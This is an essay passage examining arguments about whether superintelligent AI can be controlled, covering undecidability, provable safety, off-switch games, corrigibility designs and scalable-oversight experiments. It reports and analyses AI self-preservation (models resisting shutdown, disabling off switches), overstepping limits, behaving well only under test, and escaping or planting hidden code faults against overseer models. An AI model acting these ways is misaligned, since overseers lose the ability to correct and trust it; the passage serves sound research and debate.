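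Their other reason for pessimism comes from *busy beavers*. Among very small programs of a given size that start with a blank memory and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. In 2021 nobody had identified it even for programs with five internal states, because researchers hadn't managed to analyse about 40 of them. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if people couldn't analyse those, a superintelligence would be harder still. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge solved the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Analysing some six-state programs leads to unsolved problems about numbers, so small programs can be very hard to understand. But these are the hardest cases from a search through all possible programs, and nobody designed them to be understood.

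Nobody designs a trained neural network to be understood either, so the reply that developers can choose what to build is weaker for today's AI than for a payment program. The reply is stronger for the ordinary code around the network, which is like the £500 limit around T.

### Systems that are certain to stop

Melo and colleagues accept that judging arbitrary AI systems is undecidable and propose building only systems that are certain to stop. A neural network without loops does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. A checker could in principle try every possible input on such a network, but there are usually far too many, as with the one-page letters to the accounting AI.

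So they suggest judging each output as it appears. A second program, the judge, checks each of the network's outputs, and if an output fails, the system gives a fixed harmless answer instead. Every output then meets the judge's standard, even though nobody has verified the network. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part.

An AI agent is a model that acts, looks at the result, decides what to do next and repeats. This loop may never stop, so a judge that waits for the agent's final output may wait forever. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They note that this only makes the question of alignment decidable and doesn't guarantee that the system is aligned. A step limit also doesn't rule out harm before the system stops, since a program can empty a bank account in well under a second. Safe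 parts can also combine into an unsafe system. If an agent runs the payment program 1,000 times, it can spend £500,000 without breaking the £500 limit.

Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a checker could always tell whether a program will stop, even without a counter. A finite machine that runs long enough must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever (provided that no new input arrives). But one megabit of memory, less than a phone photo takes up, can be in about 2^1,000,000 states, so the check could take far too long to be practical. Melo and colleagues therefore want limits that make the checking feasible as well as finite.

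Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this escape fails. He agrees that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but in the worst case the check is infeasible, as it is for chess, which has roughly 10^44 positions. A 1950 theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot also implies that no procedure can verify a safety property across *all* finite systems. An AGI that keeps modifying itself might turn into any of them, so Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have a lasting guarantee. He grants that this doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

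The first point is a fair warning about the resources required. The second repeats the unjustified step from all systems to the particular one somebody is building. In the payment example, the limit holds however often T rewrites itself, provided that T cannot rewrite the surrounding code. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification assumes a method of modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply to a method that always preserves the limit. However, other theorems limit tests for choosing among an AI's proposed modifications.

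### Writing the program and the proof together

Developers could write each program together with a proof about it, instead of testing the program once it is finished. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their proposal on *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. This is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Another program checks the proof before the software runs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is reliable and takes little computation, so an untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof. However intelligent the AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of something false. Tegmark and Omohundro would also build chips that run only code with the required proof.

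Something like this already exists on a small scale. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its code does what its specification requires. They wrote it in C, an ordinary programming language that can express any computation. Rice's theorem therefore applies to C programs in general, but it did not stop them from verifying this one. However, the proof took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such work fast and routine, which looks more plausible now than it did in 2023 because AI has become much better at mathematics.

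They also think that the inner workings of neural networks are far too messy to verify easily. In their plan, networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs attached. Nobody has shown that a large language model's abilities can be preserved in this translation. If they can't, developers would have to keep the network and prove properties only of the code that restricts it.

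*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. The verifier can produce a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

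They argue that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day. Tests also can't rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. For comparison, they note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

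The comparison with bridges is apt, but it supports practical control more than guaranteed control, because engineers made collapses rare without proving that any given bridge could not fall. Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AGI, which is plausible only if "controllable" means that control is guaranteed. A developer who could accept a small chance of failure might use proofs for some components and tests for the rest.

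### What a proof about code leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not match what people wanted. The payment program could keep to its £500 limit and still send all the money to a fraudster. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A valid proof that the launch system accepted only the correct code would not have made it secure, because the code was so easy to guess.

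"Harm" is much harder to specify than a payment limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want a formal rule against actions that cause people harm, but they admit that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them from data, which brings back the risk of learning the wrong thing. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier goals, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials, and leave requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" until later. That order is sensible, but the later requirements matter most for superintelligence. A guarantee against harm also has to cover every kind of harm, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues needed only one example for their impossibility proof.

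Proofs about code also rely on assumptions about the machine that runs it. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can change data it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells, which disturbs the electric charge in the cells that hold the data. A proof that treats memory as a list of numbers would not account for this attack. Yampolskiy quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that proofs of safety would still hold after future revisions of physics. A superintelligence might find a flaw in these assumptions before its makers did.

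Dalrymple and colleagues try to account for the outside world by requiring the world model to include every future effect that matters for safety, and to overestimate the dangers where it can't be exact. Overestimating is safer, but it makes the verifier reject more of the AI's useful actions. The model for a payment program might need only a bank account and a list of suppliers, while the model for a system that talks to people would have to cover how they respond. If the model leaves out the possibility that the AI could persuade a clerk to raise the £500 limit, the proof will remain valid even if the AI does so.

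## Must people lose control of what they cannot predict or understand?

Computability theory is only one part of the case against control. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, adds arguments from the meaning of control, the limits of human understanding and impossibility results in other fields. A computer scientist at the University of Louisville, he concludes that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists for anyone to find. Roughly, his case is:

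1. Every kind of control gives up some safety or some human authority.
2. People cannot fully predict, understand or verify a system more intelligent than they are.
3. So any safeguard will be imperfect, and an imperfect safeguard eventually fails.
4. A superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from the failure.
5. So people cannot permanently control a superintelligence.

### Four ways to stop a car

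Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what happens next:

- Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
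- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it has judged that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

His argument against explicit control is a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Someone orders an explicitly controlled AI to "Disobey!" To obey, it has to disobey, but if it disobeys, it isn't following orders either. He reasons that the AI is out of control whatever it does.

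The paradox shows that no machine can obey every order a person could put into words, but neither can a soldier. If a sergeant shouted "Disobey!", a private would ask what he meant, and the sergeant would still be in command. An AI could likewise report an error and wait for a better order. The paradox doesn't make the machine dangerous or affect orders like "stop". The motorway example is a much better argument against explicit control, because the car may kill the passenger by doing exactly what she asked.

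At the other end of the list, Yampolskiy criticizes *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that the AI would serve this extrapolated humanity, whose values might horrify people today. This is a fair worry about extrapolating so far. But he also claims that any superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since one with the same values would not be very useful. That is wrong, because an adviser can share our goals and be useful for the information it has, just as a navigation app helps drivers reach the destination they chose by using traffic data they lack.

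Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as mixtures of the two extremes, which trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. He writes, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." A commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper objects that he argues poorly against two extremes and dismisses everything in between. The commenter also objects that the arguments rely on unusual senses of words, or "grossly non-central semantics". Linda Linsefors, whose feedback appears with the summary, thought the summary showed the paper's weakest parts and undersold the paper's survey of impossibility results from other fields.

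Safety and control conflict in some cases but not all. A car that won't stop on the motorway when its passenger orders it to takes control away from the passenger. Better brakes, however, make the car safer and also make the order to stop more effective. A car that warns "there is a lorry close behind, stop anyway?" is safer than one that simply stops, and the passenger still decides. Practical control can also take the form of a compromise that Yampolskiy himself allows for, in which a system gives up some capability, remains very beneficial and presents only a limited risk.

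His argument about who gives the orders is stronger. An AI that obeys every user will obey murderers, so keeping everyone safe requires limiting users' control over it. Banks have the same problem with their staff and deal with it by giving different people different powers.

Yampolskiy also points out that babies are much better off because far more intelligent adults look after them, even though the babies are not in charge. In the terms used here, the parents are aligned with the baby, but the baby doesn't control them. The example is some evidence that losing control need not mean disaster. Whether people should accept such a position depends on what they value.

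### Predicting the result without the moves

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions.
2. Then she could make the same decisions herself.
3. So she would be as intelligent as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, which is a contradiction.

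Step 3 is doubtful. Someone with the program's code could work out its decisions by hand, which might take a few million years but would require only following instructions, not cleverness. Engineers could also run a copy on the same input and see what it decides. The proof is more convincing if a person has to predict the decisions by her own judgement, before the system acts. Anyone who could always predict a chess engine's moves that way could play chess as well as the engine.

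Even then, the proof shows only that she can't predict *every* decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than guessing. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Writers on AI call this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes more capable, an observer becomes less confident about its actions and more confident about the outcome. Known facts about the world also limit what it can do. No chemist, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, for example.

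But predicting that an engine will win requires knowing that it is trying to win. Deep Blue's programmers wrote that aim into it, whereas the developers of a large neural network don't write its goals. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore argue that the claim "we need only know its goal" assumes what it is supposed to show. If a system's goal is just a summary of how it behaves, nobody can know the goal without already knowing the behaviour. If the system picked up its goal in training, goal misgeneralisation may have given it the wrong one. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. When given red paint, it paints the whole floor red. Engineers who could write in the goal directly would know what it was, which would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a technological fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to lead to AGI.

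The objection is partly right, but the charge of circularity is too strong. People constantly use past behaviour to predict future behaviour. For example, a clerk who has refused bribes for twenty years will probably refuse the next one. The same inference is weaker for an AI that may recognise tests or meet situations unlike any in its past, but it isn't circular.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add their own argument that no fairly simple procedure can predict with certainty whether a sufficiently intelligent system will do harm. They say an intelligent system can't be certain how it will decide until it has deliberated. If such a procedure existed, the system could run it on itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance, which would contradict that premise. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't rule out probable predictions. For example, a person can be fairly sure, without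 thinking it over, that she won't have ice cream for dinner.

The argument doesn't rule out every certain prediction. A prisoner who is still deciding how to spend tomorrow can be certain that she will spend it in her cell. The AI in the payment program can be just as certain that it won't pay more than £500. The argument applies only where safety depends on what the AI decides.

### Explanations, checks and the standard of 100%

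Yampolskiy calls advanced AI *unexplainable*, meaning that nobody can explain some of its decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. One of his supporting arguments is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have many more, so no human mind could fully represent those minds.

People can control things they do not fully understand. Nobody can keep track of everything in a laptop's memory, yet people switch laptops off, and no single engineer understands every part of an airliner. An overseer needs an explanation that covers what matters to her decision, which may be far shorter than a full one. But the short explanation may leave out something important, or the AI may supply a misleading one. How serious these risks are depends on the system and the task, and researchers have begun to measure them by having weaker overseers supervise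 stronger systems.

He also calls AI *unverifiable*. Even a mathematical proof deserves only very high confidence, because the people or programs that checked it may have made a mistake. This is true, but the same doubt applies to all knowledge, including the proof that there are infinitely many primes, so it isn't a special reason to fear superintelligence.

The survey that Linsefors thought more important includes a result from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that because people can't model a superintelligence, they can't control one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same theorem to cast doubt on probabilistic methods. They argue that a controller that modeled the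 AI would be about as complex as the AI and might itself need controlling.

Neither inference follows from the theorem, which describes the best possible regulator, not every adequate one. A household fuse can cut off any appliance that draws too much current, without a model of how the appliance works, because the danger shows up in one measurable quantity. No such quantity exists for the manipulation of people, so a controller meant to prevent it would need to know much more about the AI and about people.

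All these claims concern a standard of perfection: predicting every action, explaining a decision with complete accuracy, or verifying beyond any doubt. Yampolskiy writes that a controllable design "doesn't exist" and also that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". These statements are compatible only if the first refers to guaranteed control. To argue against practical control as well, he needs to explain why a small risk can't stay small.

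### Does a small risk stay small?

Yampolskiy argues that people could keep control of a superintelligence for a while, but not indefinitely. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview from June 2024, he compares permanent control to a "perpetual safety machine", in his view as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says people would have to write the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Fridman replies that getting a system to do something unintended is very different from getting it to destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy answers that the damage from a failure grows with the system's capability.

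Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down arguments from the podcast into premises. In Yampolskiy's arguments they found an unstated premise, that nobody has ever built complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. That is surely true, but as Fridman's reply suggests, safety requires only that no bug leads to a catastrophe people can't undo.

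The comparison with perpetual motion is also loose. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because energy is conserved, but no known law requires that a safe AI eventually become unsafe. A perpetual motion machine can't create energy even for a second, while Yampolskiy grants that people might keep an AI safe for years. A gambler who keeps playing is a closer comparison, since he may survive any one bet but can't count on surviving them all.

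If the chance of an irreversible disaster is *p* in each year that begins without one, the chance of a disaster within a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

| Risk per year | Chance of disaster within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% |
| 0.01%, constant | 1% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 14% |
| 0.01% at first, doubling every ten years | 77% |

Yampolskiy is right that any constant risk leads to disaster eventually. A risk of 0.01% a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster over 10,000 years. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total never rises much above 14%. A slower fall may not be enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total is only about 5% after a century, but it still approaches certainty over an unimaginably long time.

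Whether the yearly risk rises or falls matters more than where it starts. Yampolskiy expects it to rise, because AI systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and because defenders have to cover every weakness while an attacker needs only one. The risk could fall instead if people learn from smaller accidents, or stop increasing an AI's capability at a level they know how to manage. But the relevant yearly risk is the combined risk from all developers.

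Koçak and colleagues trace Yampolskiy's disagreement with LeCun to similar points. The two men both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail. If most failures are recoverable, few should be counted in the sum.

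### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. Nobody has done this for controlling superintelligence, so he puts the burden of proof on those who think it can be done, ideally by producing a method. But the usual way to show that an engineering problem is solvable is to solve it. The Wright brothers didn't begin with a proof that powered flight was possible. If safety researchers had to produce a working method before anyone funded the search for one, they could never start.

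Critics answer that impossibility hasn't been shown either. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's point that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks early failures to solve a problem are only weak evidence that it can't be solved. Yampolskiy's survey of earlier writers found no rigorous proof on either side. He offers his paper as the missing argument for impossibility, but it shows at most that control can't be guaranteed.

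He also makes a weaker argument, that success is *unlikely*. He reasons that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds and that most AI projects devote nothing to avoiding side effects, so the first AGI will in effect be a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build. But developers don't choose designs at random. Engineers build bridges even though most possible arrangements of steel and concrete aren't bridges, and the rarity of safe designs is likewise little guide to how often people looking for one will find it. Tobias Baumann, whom he quotes for the opposing view, put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 80%, partly because designers need only one approach that works.

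Releasing a powerful system is different from doing research on one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy an AI likely to lead to AGI. That seems right, and most countries treat new medicines the same way. A regulator can reject a drug because the company hasn't shown that it is safe enough, without having to prove that no safe drug could exist. Someone can therefore agree with Yampolskiy that developers should wait for better evidence but reject his claim that the evidence can never come.

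### Would machines drift away from human needs?

Remmelt Ellen, co-author of the summary of Yampolskiy's paper, and his mentor Forrest Landry think an AGI would end human life even if its makers had given it good goals. They use a stricter definition of AGI than the one here. For them it is learning machinery that sustains itself, running, repairing and manufacturing all its own parts without people. Their argument, which they call *substrate-needs convergence*, runs:

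1. Parts wear out, so the machinery must keep producing new ones, and its code keeps changing as it learns.
2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that help such parts and code to persist and multiply. Those variants become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.
3. Machines thrive in conditions that kill people. Chip-making, for example, involves melting silicon at over 1,400°C, while chips compute best when very cold.
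4. The AGI's internal controls can't detect and correct enough of these effects to stop the drift.
5. So the environment gradually comes to suit machines, and people die out.

This pressure comes from selection, much as in biological evolution, and needs no plan, unlike instrumental convergence. Ellen compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, then reproduces in the cats that eat them. The rats are far more capable than the parasite, but that doesn't protect them. Landry estimates that machinery of this kind would wipe out life across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

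The argument depends on step 4. Without it, selection is just another hazard for a well-designed AGI to manage. Ellen supports this step by pointing out that a controller has to sense its surroundings, model them, predict effects, compare those effects with its goals and correct them, and that it misses something at each stage. Inspecting code takes time and requires more code, so harmful effects may spread before the inspection ends. Worse, a filter that removes every harmful variant it detects still leaves behind the ones it misses.

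One critic replied in a published exchange that an aligned AGI powerful enough to have no rivals would foresee this problem. It would choose conditions on Earth deliberately instead of leaving them to selection, and would shut itself down if nothing else worked. It could also protect its code with error correction good enough that copies almost never change. Ellen answered that this assumes the control he is disputing, and he too put the burden of proof on the other side. He argued that error correction can preserve a string of bits but can't check whether newly learned code will have harmful effects in a complicated world.

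Ellen is right that perfect copying doesn't make learned code safe. But he shows only that control would be incomplete, and step 4 requires it to be *insufficient*. An AGI would have to notice changes that threaten people and reverse them in time, but it wouldn't have to correct every effect of every component. A drift that takes centuries would leave it a lot of time. Animal bodies face a similar problem. Cancer arises when selection favours cells that multiply at the body's expense, yet bowhead whales, with vastly more cells than a mouse, can live for about 200 years. The whales do eventually die, so the comparison isn't evidence that safety would be permanent, but it suggests that how long control lasts depends on how good the defences are, which Ellen and Landry have not measured.

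Their definition also leaves open a way for people to survive. Machinery that still needs people to mine its materials, build its chips or repair its power stations would fail if they died out. Ellen expects companies to remove that dependence, because automated labour will be cheaper.

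## Can a weaker overseer keep a stronger system under control in practice?

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, people might still keep the chance of failure acceptably low. That depends on whether a capable system would let them correct it, and whether they could tell when it needed correcting. Researchers have analysed the first question with simple games and tested the second by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. A record of real failures has also existed since July 2026.

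### Why a machine might let people stop it

Instrumental convergence gives almost any goal-directed AI a reason to avoid being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action on a human's behalf. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what she values.

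Suppose the accounting AI is deciding whether to pay a disputed invoice. It estimates a 60% chance that paying is worth +10 to the firm and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI asks the finance director and she always judges correctly, she allows the payment when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the AI gains 4 over paying at once by leaving her in control of the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

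The gain comes from the information in the director's decision. Lightning could also switch the AI off, but it is no more likely to strike before a bad payment than before a good one, so the AI would have good reason to protect itself from lightning. An AI that is certain of its objective learns nothing from the director either, so it has no reason to wait for her unless she never makes a mistake.

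Real directors do make mistakes. If she is wrong at rate *e*, whether the payment is good or bad, asking her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

At an error rate of 10%, asking is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as paying at once, and above 40% the AI serves the firm better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

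The result also requires that asking uses up nothing of value, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. If each question used up 4 units' worth of the director's time, the AI would gain nothing by asking, even if she were infallible. The director must also be the AI's only source of information about what the firm wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the AI can learn and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

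### When the machine knows better

The break-even error rate for the director falls as the AI becomes more confident that the payment is good. If the AI puts the chance that it is good at *p*, paying at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Asking is better only if *e*, the director's error rate, is less than 1 − *p*, the AI's own expected error rate if it pays at once. The director therefore has to be wrong less than 40% of the time when the AI is 60% sure, and less than 1% of the time when it is 99% sure.

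If the AI's confidence is justified, the firm is better off when the AI doesn't ask, but the danger is that the AI is overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure, but payments like this one are good only 60% of the time. It pays at once, which is worth 2 on average, although asking a director who errs 5% of the time would be worth 5.5. The director can't easily tell a reliable AI that ignores her from an overconfident one, because she would need to know whether its judgement is better than hers.

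*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other patterns of human error. An AI that is too certain of what the human wants and knows she is irrational still has less incentive to let her switch it off. Designers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible, because an AI with no idea what the firm wants can't choose which payments to propose.

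In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained a program to do it. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

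| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the program for 1.0 without asking, since that can never do much damage, and asks only about the other program, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI that shares the human's goals exactly may still be right to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

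Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer to her. A superintelligence might come close to that. However, the human's observations include her own preferences, so an AI that knew far more than she did about the world, but less about what she wanted, would still have a reason to consult her. She would have to understand its proposals well enough to judge them. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can backfire by making the AI defer less often.

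### Corrigibility by design

An alternative is to build an AI that defers no matter how sure it is. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for a corrigible AI. It should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, ensure that any system it builds also obeys shutdown commands, and otherwise do its job. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates shutting down on request from the other requirements, so a design could do the first without being fully corrigible.

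Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward score can secure all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind, where the AI can tamper with its own reward and some disasters score well. He therefore gives the AI five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
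4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The AI maximises a weighted sum in which the safety scores carry much more weight than the task. Suppose waiting for approval earns 100 points and acting without it loses 100. If truthfulness, caution and the task together can change the total by at most 150 points, they can't make up for the 200 points the AI would give up by skipping approval. An AI that is 99% sure about the invoice therefore still asks. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, any AI that maximises this sum waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. The proof holds even if the human makes mistakes, and however information is divided between the human and the AI.

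Safety then depends largely on the human who gives approval. Nayebi shows that a corrigible AI can still do more harm than good, because it will carry out a bad plan that a careless overseer approves. His guarantee that people benefit assumes that the overseer switches the AI off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, given what she knows.

The theorem about many decisions in a row needs stronger assumptions. Developers would have to train the AI to estimate the five scores, and the theorem's limit on the chance of failure rises in proportion to the error in those estimates. The error has to be small in *every* situation the AI could meet. Low average error on test examples isn't enough, because it doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation. Nayebi calls the remaining problem an ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation. Researchers work on this problem every day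 but haven't solved it.

The theorem also covers only extremely short-sighted systems. The AI multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ for each step it has to wait. Every safety margin must exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the limit on the total reward in one step. Under Nayebi's definitions, *M* is more than four times the weight on caution, and the smallest safety margin is less than that weight. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which puts γ below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1/81 of its value. Nayebi lists adjusting the weights for far-sighted systems as future work, but no choice of weights is enough under these conditions, because *M* rises with them. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a far-sighted AI could be corrigible.

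The multi-step guarantee of benefit is even weaker. By Nayebi's own condition, it is informative only if the lowest expected task value of any safe step is at least the maximum possible for a step, so every step would have to be perfect. He also assumes that any system the AI creates inherits the same five scores unchanged. If an attacker could alter them, no procedure could decide for every altered AI whether it would ever misbehave, for the same reason that no procedure can judge every version of HaltHarm. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but this doesn't cover what the AI does afterwards.

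Other designs have different weak points. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an AI with no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, so it would have no reason to act to prevent its shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of switching itself off and placing its off button just outside an inner enclosure. An AI able to escape that enclosure would press the button, and its makers would learn that they should not build anything stronger. The design's guarantee assumes that they foresee every dangerous capability, that capability doesn't jump past this warning level in one step, that the AI really pursues shutdown, and that people stop building stronger systems once the button has been pressed.

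Developers don't yet build their main models in any of these ways. A 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited by *ShutdownMod* (2026), reports that unfinished tasks lead some of the most advanced models to resist shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes corrigibility in a system that can resist as an open research question.

### Oversight across a capability gap

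An overseer must be able to spot mistakes by a willing AI and deception by an unwilling one. *Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of this oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system.

In one study, researchers set language models against each other in four games. One side, the Guard, tried to maintain oversight, and the other, the Houdini, tried to defeat it. The researchers rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

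They then estimated how well *nested* oversight would work. In this scheme, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points with the best number of steps.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater capability | Estimated success |
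|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify one secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7% is by far the highest of the four, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The other three rates are very low for a safety measure. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

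These percentages are forecasts that assume the lines fitted to the results will continue. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis did better because they more often produced a fault that worked, not because they were better at hiding it. The Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the escape had succeeded. The Guards could rely only on their own judgement, whereas a real developer can also restrict what the AI can access.

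Oversight did not always get harder as both the overseer and the system improved. In debates, judges got better as their general capability increased, while debaters hardly did. In games like this, several small steps of oversight work better than one large one. The reverse was true for hidden faults in code, which is unwelcome because AI now writes much of the code at AI companies.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which one model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that balances right and wrong verdicts, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In one of the successful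 pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, against 62.5% for the model it was judging, so a weak judge can supervise a much stronger model on some tasks.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings. The answers were also easy for the researchers to verify, unlike most of the work people would want a superintelligence to do.

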